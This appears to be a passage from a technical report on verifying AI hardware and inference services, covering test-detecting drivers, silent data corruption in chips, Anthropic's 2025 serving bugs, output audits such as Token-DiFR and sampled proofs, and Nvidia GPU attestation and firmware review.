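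Contag and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to discover a software defeat device during a standard emissions test. Tests designed to find such devices may work better. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious emission controls by testing the vehicle, without reading its software.

Renaming the program is an even easier test. TechPowerUp described how the website Tech Report tested an Intel graphics driver by renaming a later benchmark from "3DMarkVantage.exe" to "3DMarkVintage.exe". Performance changed substantially. Only the name had changed, so the driver must have been responding to it, which Futuremark's rules by then prohibited. An AI test laboratory could rename every kernel and make harmless changes to the code, then look for a difference in speed or output.

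Renaming a test once is not enough, however. Futuremark's patch had disabled Nvidia's optimisations for 3DMark03, but Tom's Hardware found that a later driver had reactivated them, raising the GeForceFX 5900 Ultra's score from 4,729 to 5,715. 3DCenter's *ATi & nVidia in driver "optimizations" race* reported that the patch had never disabled all of them. Renaming also reveals only differences that the tester measures. If a driver clears memory between users only when it recognises a test, the speed scores may be much the same under either name.

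### Retail samples, live traffic and rivals

Testers can avoid units specially prepared by the vendor by buying the product from a shop. But Volkswagen's test-detecting software was in the cars that customers bought, and routine checks on those cars did not expose it. Buying from a shop is therefore useful mainly when combined with a test that the software is unlikely to recognise.

Sampling production use is a more direct way to prevent software from recognising a test. The West Virginia researchers measured car emissions on real roads, and an AI auditor could rerun a random sample of users' requests on a trusted machine. If the auditor chooses the sample after the answers have gone out, the software can't identify in advance which requests will be checked. This would soon expose a runtime that served a cheaper model to a tenth of its users. Rare faults would take much longer to find. At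 1,000 checks a day, an auditor would need nearly three years to have a 63% chance of catching a one-in-a-million deviation. If the auditor rechecks 1% of all traffic, an attacker who sends a single triggered request escapes detection 99% of the time.

Competitors also have a reason to expose cheating, so Khronos lets them review each other's test logs and MLPerf adds audits to its peer review. Paying members of Futuremark's beta programme first noticed the strange sky. AMD and Intel were among the members, but Futuremark did not name who reported it. In 2010 Nvidia accused AMD of lowering image quality in games to gain speed, according to Tom's Hardware.

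Rivalry does not always prevent cheating, though. In 1998 the EPA accused seven makers of heavy-duty engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, of using defeat devices. When much of an industry shares a practice, no company gains by exposing it. Competitors also care most about cheating that loses them sales, such as inflated speed claims. A chip that leaks its users' data when it receives a secret signal doesn't affect competitors' sales until the leak is discovered.

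## Does a pass hold for every chip sold and every later software version?

Even a test that no software can recognise checks only the machine it runs on. A certificate based on it might cover a chip design, such as Nvidia's H100, or an individual chip. It might also cover one software version in one configuration, meaning a particular model, batch size, number format and set of options. Testing one chip can reveal a design mistake because every copy has it. A manufacturing defect may affect one copy in a thousand, and a software fault may arrive with the next update. Khronos's carry-over rule, which extends a pass to similar chips and slightly revised drivers, makes most sense for design mistakes.

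### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption is a problem of individual chips. Facebook, now Meta, began investigating it in 2018 and reported in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) that it had found hundreds of affected processors. These processors had lasting faults and repeated their errors, unlike a healthy chip in which stray radiation can flip a bit at random. Google described similar faults that year in *Cores that don't count*. Some chips leave the factory defective, some wear out, and others differ slightly in timing, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today.

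The best recent figures come from Google. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data at some point in their lives. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and newer generations were not clearly better. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound because their tests miss some faulty chips. Meta (2025) also put the rate at about one device in a thousand.

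At that rate, a laboratory that bought 100 chips and tested them perfectly would have a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 that were faulty or would become so.

Factory tests miss these chips partly because manufacturers can rarely test each chip for more than a few minutes. Many tests also assume simple faults, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, whereas a real defect may appear only at a certain voltage, temperature and clock speed. Other defects develop later. Google sent some of its faulty chips back to their vendors, and 29% of those chips failed tests they had passed in the factory. The vendors could not reproduce any fault in another 36%. Training a large language model puts chips under severe stress, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that this can activate hidden defects that factory stress tests would probably miss.

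A defective chip may also work correctly for weeks. Mitra and colleagues checked accelerators they knew to be defective and found a median rate of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 45 days. If errors came at random at that rate, a four-hour test would catch such a chip only 0.4% of the time, and a test would have to run for about 136 days to have a 95% chance of catching it. These estimates are rough because real errors come in bursts and a good test concentrates on likely weaknesses.

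### Effects on training and on answers

Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs to silent data corruption. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026) counted 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical errors in a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, 5.5% of the total. They traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

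Interruptions alert engineers to a fault, but faulty hardware can also corrupt training without interrupting it. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's checks with the same models trained on healthy servers. During initial training, the loss, the measure of error that engineers usually watch, looked the same on both, while the models' weights drifted apart. Most models fine-tuned on the faulty servers were about as accurate as those fine-tuned on healthy servers. But on one faulty server the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model scored zero on a reading test where the model from a healthy server scored 91%.

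Corruption after training is probably a more serious problem for a safety claim than corruption during training. Evaluators test the model that users will receive, including any weights that a fault altered during training, but their results do not apply to answers that a fault alters after release. Meta warns that one faulty chip can give wrong results to thousands of users and that corrupted outputs can bypass privacy or integrity policies, but it does not say how often this happens.

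Experiments on inference have so far used artificial faults. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits while an A100 ran six small language models. They found that the effect of a flip depended on the task's difficulty and the model's size and design. Their benchmarks covered reasoning, summarising and general text, but not refusals of harmful requests.

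Software checks that look only for infinities and "not a number" values, as programs commonly do, would miss most corrupted values. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU and examined 600 million corrupted values. Only about 1% were infinities or "not a number", half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary but incorrect numbers.

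### Screening chips in service

Because factory tests miss so much, large operators keep testing chips after installation. On one of Google's server platforms, a few days of testing before the machines did any work found 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Tests during idle time or repairs found another 29%, checks built into applications found 10%, and warning signs such as repeated crashes led to the other 49%. If most of a processor's crashes occur on one core, for example, that core is probably faulty. A certificate issued at installation would have predated 88% of these discoveries.

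Meta runs slow, thorough tests on each server every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. It also runs tests lasting milliseconds or seconds alongside ordinary work, and these cover the whole fleet within days. Meta (2022) reported that the short tests could find 70% of the corruption in 15 days, while the thorough tests might take six months to find the same corruption. Only the thorough tests could find the other 30%.

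Vendors supply diagnostic tools too, but two large customers found them inadequate. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that Nvidia's tool caught only 70% of cases. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Meta developed for its AMD GPUs. The GPUs in a server perform the same work, and software removes the server from use if one GPU's result differs from all the others. When used to screen new servers, the check caught more than twice as much corruption as the vendor's tool. A clean result from the vendor's diagnostic may therefore mean little, and a verifier should ask which tests a chip has passed.

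Chips can also be screened while they work. When a training step looks suspicious, Google's system immediately repeats it and compares checksums from each chip. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system repeated 0.25% of steps and that 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one step in 6,700. The system identified faulty chips within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier training runs.

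However, the system repeats a step only if the step looks suspicious, and the loss on Ma and colleagues' faulty servers often looked normal. Close observation can also make a fault rarer, so hardware can behave better during a test without anyone having programmed it to. One of those servers seldom made errors when the researchers compared its results after each small part of the calculation, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared less often. The frequent comparisons left the chips less busy, which probably reduced the errors.

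Google also learned that its tests could still be missing many defective chips when they were finding fewer and fewer. Several times this decline made the tests seem comprehensive, and then further tests found many more defective chips.

### Anthropic's faulty releases

A faulty chip often gives different results from its neighbours, but a software fault can affect all of them in the same way. One such software fault was the XLA compiler bug that degraded some of Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025. Claude normally samples each token from only the most probable candidates, up to a combined probability of typically 99% or 99.9%. Sorting the candidates is slow because the model is spread over tens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster routine, approximate top-k, to find the most probable ones. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but on TPUs the bug sometimes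 made it drop the most likely one.

The bug surfaced on 25 or 26 August, when Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens and removed the workaround that had hidden it. It appeared only in some configurations, and the same code gave correct results on CPUs. The bug was already in the XLA compiler and the change was in Anthropic's own code, so a certificate for that version of XLA would have remained valid throughout.

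Anthropic withdrew the new code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, after nine or ten days. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution.

Two other faults overlapped with this one. The routing error began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A wrong setting introduced on 25 August made some TPU servers insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September.

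Anthropic's usual checks, which included trying releases on small groups of users first, missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three faults looked like random variation because they caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

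Anthropic switched to an exact top-k routine, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some operations to 32-bit arithmetic. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also planned to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

### What retesting every release would require

Anthropic's report lists four changes between 5 and 29 August that caused or worsened a fault. The company presumably made many other changes that caused no trouble, so a certificate that expired with every change might last only a few days.

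Published run times for AI conformance suites are scarce, but MLPerf's auditors spend at least four hours on each system, so four hours per configuration is a plausible estimate. Suppose a company serves five models on three kinds of chip, with ten batch sizes and two cache formats. Testing all 300 configurations would take 1,200 hours per release. If each configuration needs 20 chips, the total is 24,000 chip-hours, or an hour and a half on the cluster that trained Llama 3. To finish within a day, the company would need 1,000 chips running continuously.

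A leading AI company could afford this, though an independent laboratory probably could not. Testing each configuration with four sampling settings and three driver versions would multiply the work by 12 and require 12,000 chips. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one request in 10,000, testers would need to run about 30,000 requests per configuration, or nine million for the original 300.

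Retesting every chip after each software release would not be worth the time. With weekly releases, a four-hour test would use 2.4% of the fleet's time and, by the earlier estimate, would catch fewer than 1% of the defective chips each time. Operators do better to screen chips on a schedule separate from releases, as Google and Meta do.

Risk-based retesting takes less work because it covers only what a change is likely to affect. After Anthropic rewrote its code for choosing tokens, for example, testers could have tested that code intensively on TPUs at many batch sizes, and might well have found the compiler bug. But they would probably have rated the load-balancing change as lowest risk, and that change greatly increased the number of degraded answers. A sensible scheme would therefore also include a small, random selection of tests after every change, however routine. The verifier should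 set the risk categories, since a vendor in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor.

Continuous monitoring can catch faults that nobody predicted, including those in chips that fail months after installation and in configurations that no tester tried. It would suit the routing error, because a fault that affects 0.8% of requests soon appears in a large enough sample. But some users receive bad answers before anyone notices. That may be tolerable for a small loss of quality, which the operator can reverse, but the operator can't undo the leak of a conversation to a stranger. Changes that could affect isolation therefore need full retesting before release, even if monitoring is enough for most other changes.

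## Can outsiders check a running inference service instead?

Anthropic could investigate its faulty releases of 2025 using its own weights, logs and servers, but a customer or auditor usually sees only the text a service returns. That text is useful evidence because it is produced by the chip, driver, compiler and settings in use at that moment, including any recent update. But no specification lists the right answer to a live request, so an outsider needs either a trusted copy of the model for comparison or a proof from the provider.

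### Checks from the model's developer

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies run the models and sell access. Users complained that Kimi K2 handled tools, such as web search, unreliably on some of these services. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes the checker that the company released in response. It sends 4,000 requests to each provider and records when the model decides to call a tool. The similarity score is

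F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's own service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider also made. In early results, some providers reached only 61% to 72%, according to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*.

These figures look worse than they are, because the model's choices are partly random. Moonshot's own service averaged only 76% on repeated runs of Kimi K2 Thinking, so the company set the pass mark at 73%. In the latest results on the project's page, dated 15 November 2025, two of 14 deployments fell below that mark, with 72% and 68%. On another version of the model, with a pass mark of 80%, Groq scored 70% and Nebius 51%. Together passed on similarity for that version, but 28% of its tool calls did not follow the required format.

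A provider can get a low score without having swapped or shrunk the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an engineer running the published weights on vLLM got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The runtime left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, garbled empty messages in the conversation history, and rejected tool calls whose labels had an unexpected form. Moonshot's fixes to the prompt template raised the total to about 1,000. Much of the remaining gap came from calls to tools that the user had not offered, which Moonshot's service blocks with a component separate from the weights.

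Moonshot later released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

| Check | Task | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests with various settings | A service that does not enforce the model's required settings |
| OCRBench | Five-minute test of reading text in images | A broken image pipeline |
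| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics problems with long answers | Cache bugs and quantisation damage that short tests miss |
| Tool calls | The earlier K2 test | Wrong decisions to call a tool, or badly formed calls |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks | Failures in long agent work |

A provider must pass the first check before going on to the others. The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. Moonshot published everything except the SWE-Bench test and promised a public leaderboard. It also gives makers of inference software early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

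Other developers have similar tools. Kundel (2025), *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, is OpenAI's guide for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It starts with a quick test of tool calls, on which a sound service should produce no invalid requests and score above 90%. Kundel warns that passing this test does not guarantee accuracy, and recommends comparing the service's scores on mathematics, science and health questions with OpenAI's own. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* documents a 102-prompt checker from the Chinese developer MiniMax. The checker tests for symptoms of known faults, such as Russian letters in an answer to a Japanese question, or a three-word phrase repeated four or more times.

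These tools are suited to catching mistakes by honest providers. They would be less effective against a dishonest provider, which could recognise the prompts because Moonshot has published half of its tool-call test set. None is known to test whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Moonshot also competes with the providers it grades, although anyone can rerun the published tests.

### Judging a service by its text

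A dishonest provider might answer one request in ten with a cheaper model. No single answer would reveal this, so the tester has to look for a pattern across many. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey of 17 resellers in which 45.8% of the services failed an identity check, and some sold the small GLM-4-9B as GPT-5.

Distribution tests compare a batch of answers with what the claimed model would typically write. But honest providers' answers also differ, because each provider chooses its own temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and may penalise repetition or add hidden instructions. A test that treats every such difference as fraud will accuse honest providers, while a more tolerant test may miss fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, adapted two earlier methods, Model Equality Testing and the Rank-based Uniformity Test, to tolerate a realistic range of honest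 settings. Neither adapted test detected 10% substitution in any of the paper's 200-request audits.

TokenRhythm's own method runs the claimed model over each answer and measures how surprising the words are. For a token at position t, let s be its surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability), H the surprisal the model would expect there, and σ² the variance. The answer's score is

z = Σ(s − H)/√(Σσ²).

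An honest provider's unusual settings shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more of these than in simulated honest services, that suggests another model wrote some of them.

The researchers tried this on 26 real services that they had classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of GPU time. But when the substitute was an older release of the same model, served by its developer with default settings, the method never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

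Auditors also cannot reliably detect quantisation from text alone. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple classifier based on letter patterns separated quantised copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from the original almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the eight-billion-parameter version. These audits need no help from the provider and cost only a few cents each, so they are a good way to decide which services to examine more closely, though I would not revoke a certificate on the basis of one audit alone.

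### Token-DiFR: replaying an answer with the same random numbers

Outsiders can run much stricter checks if the provider shares its random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), relies on how common runtimes choose a token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score ℓ. The runtime draws a random number g for each token, multiplies it by the temperature T, adds it to ℓ and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all the random draws, so two machines with the same seed should pick the same token unless their scores differ.

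The customer sends a prompt with a known seed and receives an answer. The verifier then feeds both the prompt and the answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position. Because the copy follows the provider's text throughout, an early difference doesn't invalidate the later comparisons. The copy can also process all the positions at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer.

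If the provider returned token c and the verifier would have chosen v, the score for that position is

δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c]),

with every number taken from the verifier's own calculation. If the tokens match, δ is zero. If the verifier's favourite totals 14.3 and the provider's token totals 14.1, δ is 0.2, which could be rounding noise. A token far behind the favourite gets a large δ, which the method caps so that a few extreme cases don't dominate. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from runs it knows to be honest.

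Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. Token-DiFR could distinguish a model with four-bit weights from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a batch from the quantised model scored higher than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting an eight-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because more than 95% of the tokens often still matched. Detecting a quantised cache is useful for safety because Xu and colleagues found that it can weaken a model's refusals.

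Hardware differences between honest runs can hide small deviations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, pooling honest runs from A100 and H200 GPUs widened the range of acceptable scores. The standard test could then no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that chose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare, large differences made the bug detectable again with 10,000 tokens. The test also worked well again when it used the same GPU and software as the provider.

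Someone still has to decide which setups count as honest. Hugging Face's widely used implementation of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed from the reference about as much as an eight-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest pool for their main results. A verifier that included it would have accused fewer providers but missed more quantisation.

Few customers can use the full method today, because it requires the weights, the provider's exact sampling procedure and control of the seed. Sampling at temperature zero uses no random numbers, so anyone with the weights can run a simpler version. In November 2025 the researchers used this version to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's were close to an eight-bit version, as both companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras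 and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could defeat this version by running the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

A verifier can learn little about the calculation from a token, because a damaged model often picks the same one as an intact model would. It can learn much more from activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. With TOPLOC, an earlier method, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer and sends them in compressed form with the answer. Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, instead combines thousands of activations into a few numbers through a random projection that both sides know. The verifier replays the text and measures the distance between its numbers and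 the provider's.

Activation-DiFR detected four-bit weights from two tokens. To detect an eight-bit cache when the provider and verifier both used H200s, it needed less than half a byte of extra data per token. When the provider used an A100 and the verifier used an H200, it needed about seven bytes to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

Fingerprints do not show that the model chose the words. A provider could write any text it liked, run the proper model over it and send perfect fingerprints. This would save little money, because the provider would still have to run the proper model, so fingerprints work well against cost-cutting. A verifier worried that a provider might insert its own words into answers should also use Token-DiFR.

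### Proofs for a sample of requests

None of these replay methods lets an outsider check a model whose weights are secret. The provider can instead publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights that the provider can't later match to different weights. It then has to prove that the committed model produced a given answer. Proofs take a lot of computation, so two systems from 2026 require only a sample of them.

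In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) have an auditor pose as an ordinary customer. With every answer, the provider returns a commitment to the scores from which it chose the tokens. The auditor reveals itself and demands a proof only after receiving the answer, when it is too late for the provider to use a better model for that request. The provider must then recompute the scores with the committed model at full precision and prove how much they differ from the ones it used.

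Rounding produces few large differences when a service runs the model honestly. With Llama 3 70B, 0.017% of the differences exceeded the researchers' first threshold when the model ran in 16 bits, compared with 1.7% in eight bits and 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B was substituted. The researchers then set a strict rule for individual answers to keep false alarms below an estimated one in 100,000 requests. This rule flagged 42% to 99% of answers from a substitute model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from eight-bit weights.

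The extra record-keeping slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer, which is practical if auditors ask for a few thousand a day from a service that handles billions of requests. The prototype ran the check inside a protected area of an Intel processor instead of producing a mathematical proof, so the auditor had to trust that hardware. The design also assumes that the provider cheats only to save or make money, does so on at least 10% of requests, and can't recognise the auditor.

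In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) sample parts of the calculation as well. The provider divides the model's work on a request into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass between them. It must then prove the first and last chunks, which tie the calculation to the prompt and answer, along with others chosen at random. For Llama 2 70B, the provider proved five of the 163 chunks. The proof took 21 minutes, and the verifier checked it in 46 seconds without the weights.

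Only three of those five chunks were chosen at random, from 161 candidates, so a single faulty chunk had a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of being selected. Auditors would need 37 independent audits of the same fault to have a 50% chance of finding it, and 160 to have a 95% chance. The random selection must also come from outside the provider, because a provider that could work it out would keep changing its commitments until the faulty chunk was not selected. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

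Running the model in the exact whole-number arithmetic that proof systems need took 97.4% of the time, which implies more than 13 hours for a text of at most eight tokens. The whole-number version is also a slightly different model. For the small TinyLlama, its top choice matched the original's at about 85% of positions. A provider could serve customers with the ordinary model and later prove a separate run of the whole-number one, and the proof would not cover the run that served customers.

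Proving times are falling quickly. Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg 2026) reported proving every step of a 4,096-token sequence from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Sable is meant for models with open weights, because each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs could expose a secret model. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, keeps the weights hidden, but by default each proof checks only one token.

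Sable also changes the model. Its whole-number version of Qwen2.5 picked the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But Kadadekar's work on quantisation showed that refusals can collapse while general quality is largely preserved, so a developer would need to repeat its safety evaluations on the whole-number version. The provider would also have to serve that version to customers.

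### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a share α of answers is wrong and each audit catches a wrong answer with probability d. The number of random audits needed for a 99% chance of at least one detection is

n = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − αd).

If every audit is perfect, n is 44 when 10% of answers are wrong and about 4,600 when 0.1% are wrong, regardless of the size of the service. Imperfect audits need far larger samples, as the table shows for the weakest eight-bit result from Guo and colleagues and for a single faulty chunk in Lim and Yong's 70B run.

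| Share of answers that are wrong | Perfect audit | Guo and colleagues (d = 1.3%) | Lim and Yong (d = 1.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | about 3,500 | about 2,500 |
| 1% | 459 | about 35,000 | about 25,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | about 350,000 | about 250,000 |

A complete proof can therefore be cheaper. At Solberg's price, 4,600 proofs would cost about $295. False alarms are also a problem for weaker audits. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a run of 350,000 audits would flag an honest provider three or four times. Cheating on 0.1% of requests would add only four or five real detections.

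All these figures assume that wrong answers are spread at random through the traffic. If an attacker alters only one customer's answers, that customer has a much better chance of catching the attack by checking its own answers.

### What correct answers show about the driver and chip

An audit of outputs covers every layer that can change an answer. Quantised weights, a compiler bug, a driver that takes shortcuts and a defective chip can all make the tokens differ from the reference, and the auditor doesn't have to read the vendor's code or trust its error reports. However, the audit won't show which layer caused the difference. Tracing vLLM's problems with Kimi K2 took a detailed investigation, even though the weights and code were open.

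Replay requires trusting the verifier's machine instead of the provider's. If both machines have the same faulty compiler, they may make the same mistake and produce matching outputs. Using a different manufacturer's chip would reduce this risk but add numerical noise. A mathematical proof avoids this tradeoff because the verifier can check it on an ordinary processor. Sable's verifier needs one CPU core for less than a minute.

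The reference commitment also has to match the weights that the developer evaluated for safety. A commitment identifies a particular set of weights but doesn't show that they are the ones evaluated, so whoever ran the evaluation would have to calculate or confirm the commitment at the time.

An outsider who checks that a service's answers are correct learns almost nothing about whether programs are isolated from each other. A GPU with the LeftoverLocals flaw gave the victim the right answer while another program copied the victim's data from local memory. Token-DiFR might help against compromised software that hides stolen data in its choice of words, because a fixed seed leaves very few words to choose from. It can't detect data that leaves through memory or over the network.

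The same is true of functions that don't affect the audited answers. A driver could contain a remote off switch, or under-report how much work the chip has done, and still return every token correctly. Lim and Yong similarly note that their own system does not prove how much physical computation took place, even when the provider proves every chunk.

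## What do attestation, code review and formal proof add to testing?

A verifier looking for leaks or a hidden off switch needs evidence about the software itself as well as its outputs. Attestation can identify the firmware a chip has loaded, a reviewer can read that firmware's source code, and a formal proof can rule out whole classes of compiler error. A verifier can also avoid some of the vendor's code by using a third-party driver.

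### How an Nvidia GPU identifies its firmware

Nvidia introduced GPU attestation with the H100 as part of its confidential computing mode. In this mode, the customer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts, and the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange, so the cloud operator can't read either. Before sending anything secret, the customer uses attestation to check that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. Nvidia has published few details of the process, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed much of it by intercepting traffic between the driver and an H100 (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

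Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, permanent boot code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before loading it. The GPU also measures its firmware by computing hashes, short codes that change if any part of the firmware changes. It combines some of these measurements with its secret to create a second key, the attestation key, which it certifies with the first key.

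A checking program in the customer's virtual machine then takes four steps:

1. It collects five certificates that link the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.
2. It checks the signatures and contacts an Nvidia server to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a signed report from the GPU, including a fresh random number in the request so that nobody can replay an old report. The report contains 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
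4. It downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares them with the measurements.

If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state. The customer can also leave the comparison to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the result includes a single true-or-false value for the whole check.

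The newer Blackwell GPUs work in much the same way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a customer checking the CPU's evidence about the virtual machine together with the GPU's report. Servers with several GPUs are harder to check. On the B300, customers can share the switches that connect the GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer can confirm that the GPUs are in confidential mode and their connections are healthy, but can't yet get attestation evidence of which program controls the switches or how it routes data.

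### What a match leaves open

A match is good evidence that the GPU has loaded firmware Nvidia approves. This helps customers rely on tests done on another machine, because a laboratory can test a particular firmware version and customers can check that their own GPUs run it. A match doesn't rule out silent data corruption, because a defective chip loads the same firmware as a healthy one.

Nvidia's attestation check covers less of the driver than customers might expect. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that a GPU still passed after they had modified Nvidia's kernel driver. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the kernel driver.

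The kernel driver runs on the CPU, so the CPU's attestation has to cover it. A verifier that checked only the GPU's report could approve a machine with an altered driver. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* puts the driver and the inference server in one disk image for the virtual machine. The operator must register the image's hash before the system releases any production keys.

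Nvidia controls nearly every part of the GPU check. It issues the device certificates and signs the firmware. It also hosts the reference values, which its documentation says it generates when it builds the driver and firmware. Intel offers a separate service that can verify the CPU, but the GPU's result still depends on Nvidia's reference values.

Attestation protects customers from the cloud operator and outside attackers, but not from the vendor. If a government ordered Nvidia to put a back door in its next firmware release, Nvidia would generate matching reference values as usual, and every GPU with the back door would pass attestation. There is no sign that this has happened. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification based on features built into chips. They expect it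 to remain possible to circumvent such verification until research makes substantial progress.

Approved firmware can also have weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and GPU encrypted the contents of their commands but left most of the metadata readable. A malicious operator could alter some of that metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Gu and colleagues also scanned about four million positions in the GPU's control registers from the host machine. Confidential mode hid almost all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what all of those do. They could not judge the security of the path that CUDA programs use, because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some attestation systems.

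### Firmware review under S.A.F.E.

Someone who can read the source code may find a back door that no test triggers. Contag and colleagues, for example, worked out exactly how Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests by studying the engine software.

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, launched a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. with Microsoft and Google in 2023. Cloud companies had each been commissioning their own audits of the same devices, and the programme lets them share one. Under OCP's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), the vendor chooses a reviewer from a list of approved firms and agrees the scope of the work. The vendor can't control the reviewer's company, and OCP can suspend a reviewer if it doubts the firm's competence or independence. Still, fewer vendors might choose a reviewer known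 for being strict.

OCP S.A.F.E. reviewers see far more than Khronos's do. According to *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a vendor provides internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers, and the review can include the firmware's source code. The most basic review looks for programming errors, hard-coded passwords, leftover debugging functions and ways around the signature check at start-up. A broader review also covers the boundaries between components, and the most demanding one adds physical attacks. On one device, Kondziela and colleagues quickly showed that an attacker could plausibly bypass the signature check by disturbing the main chip.

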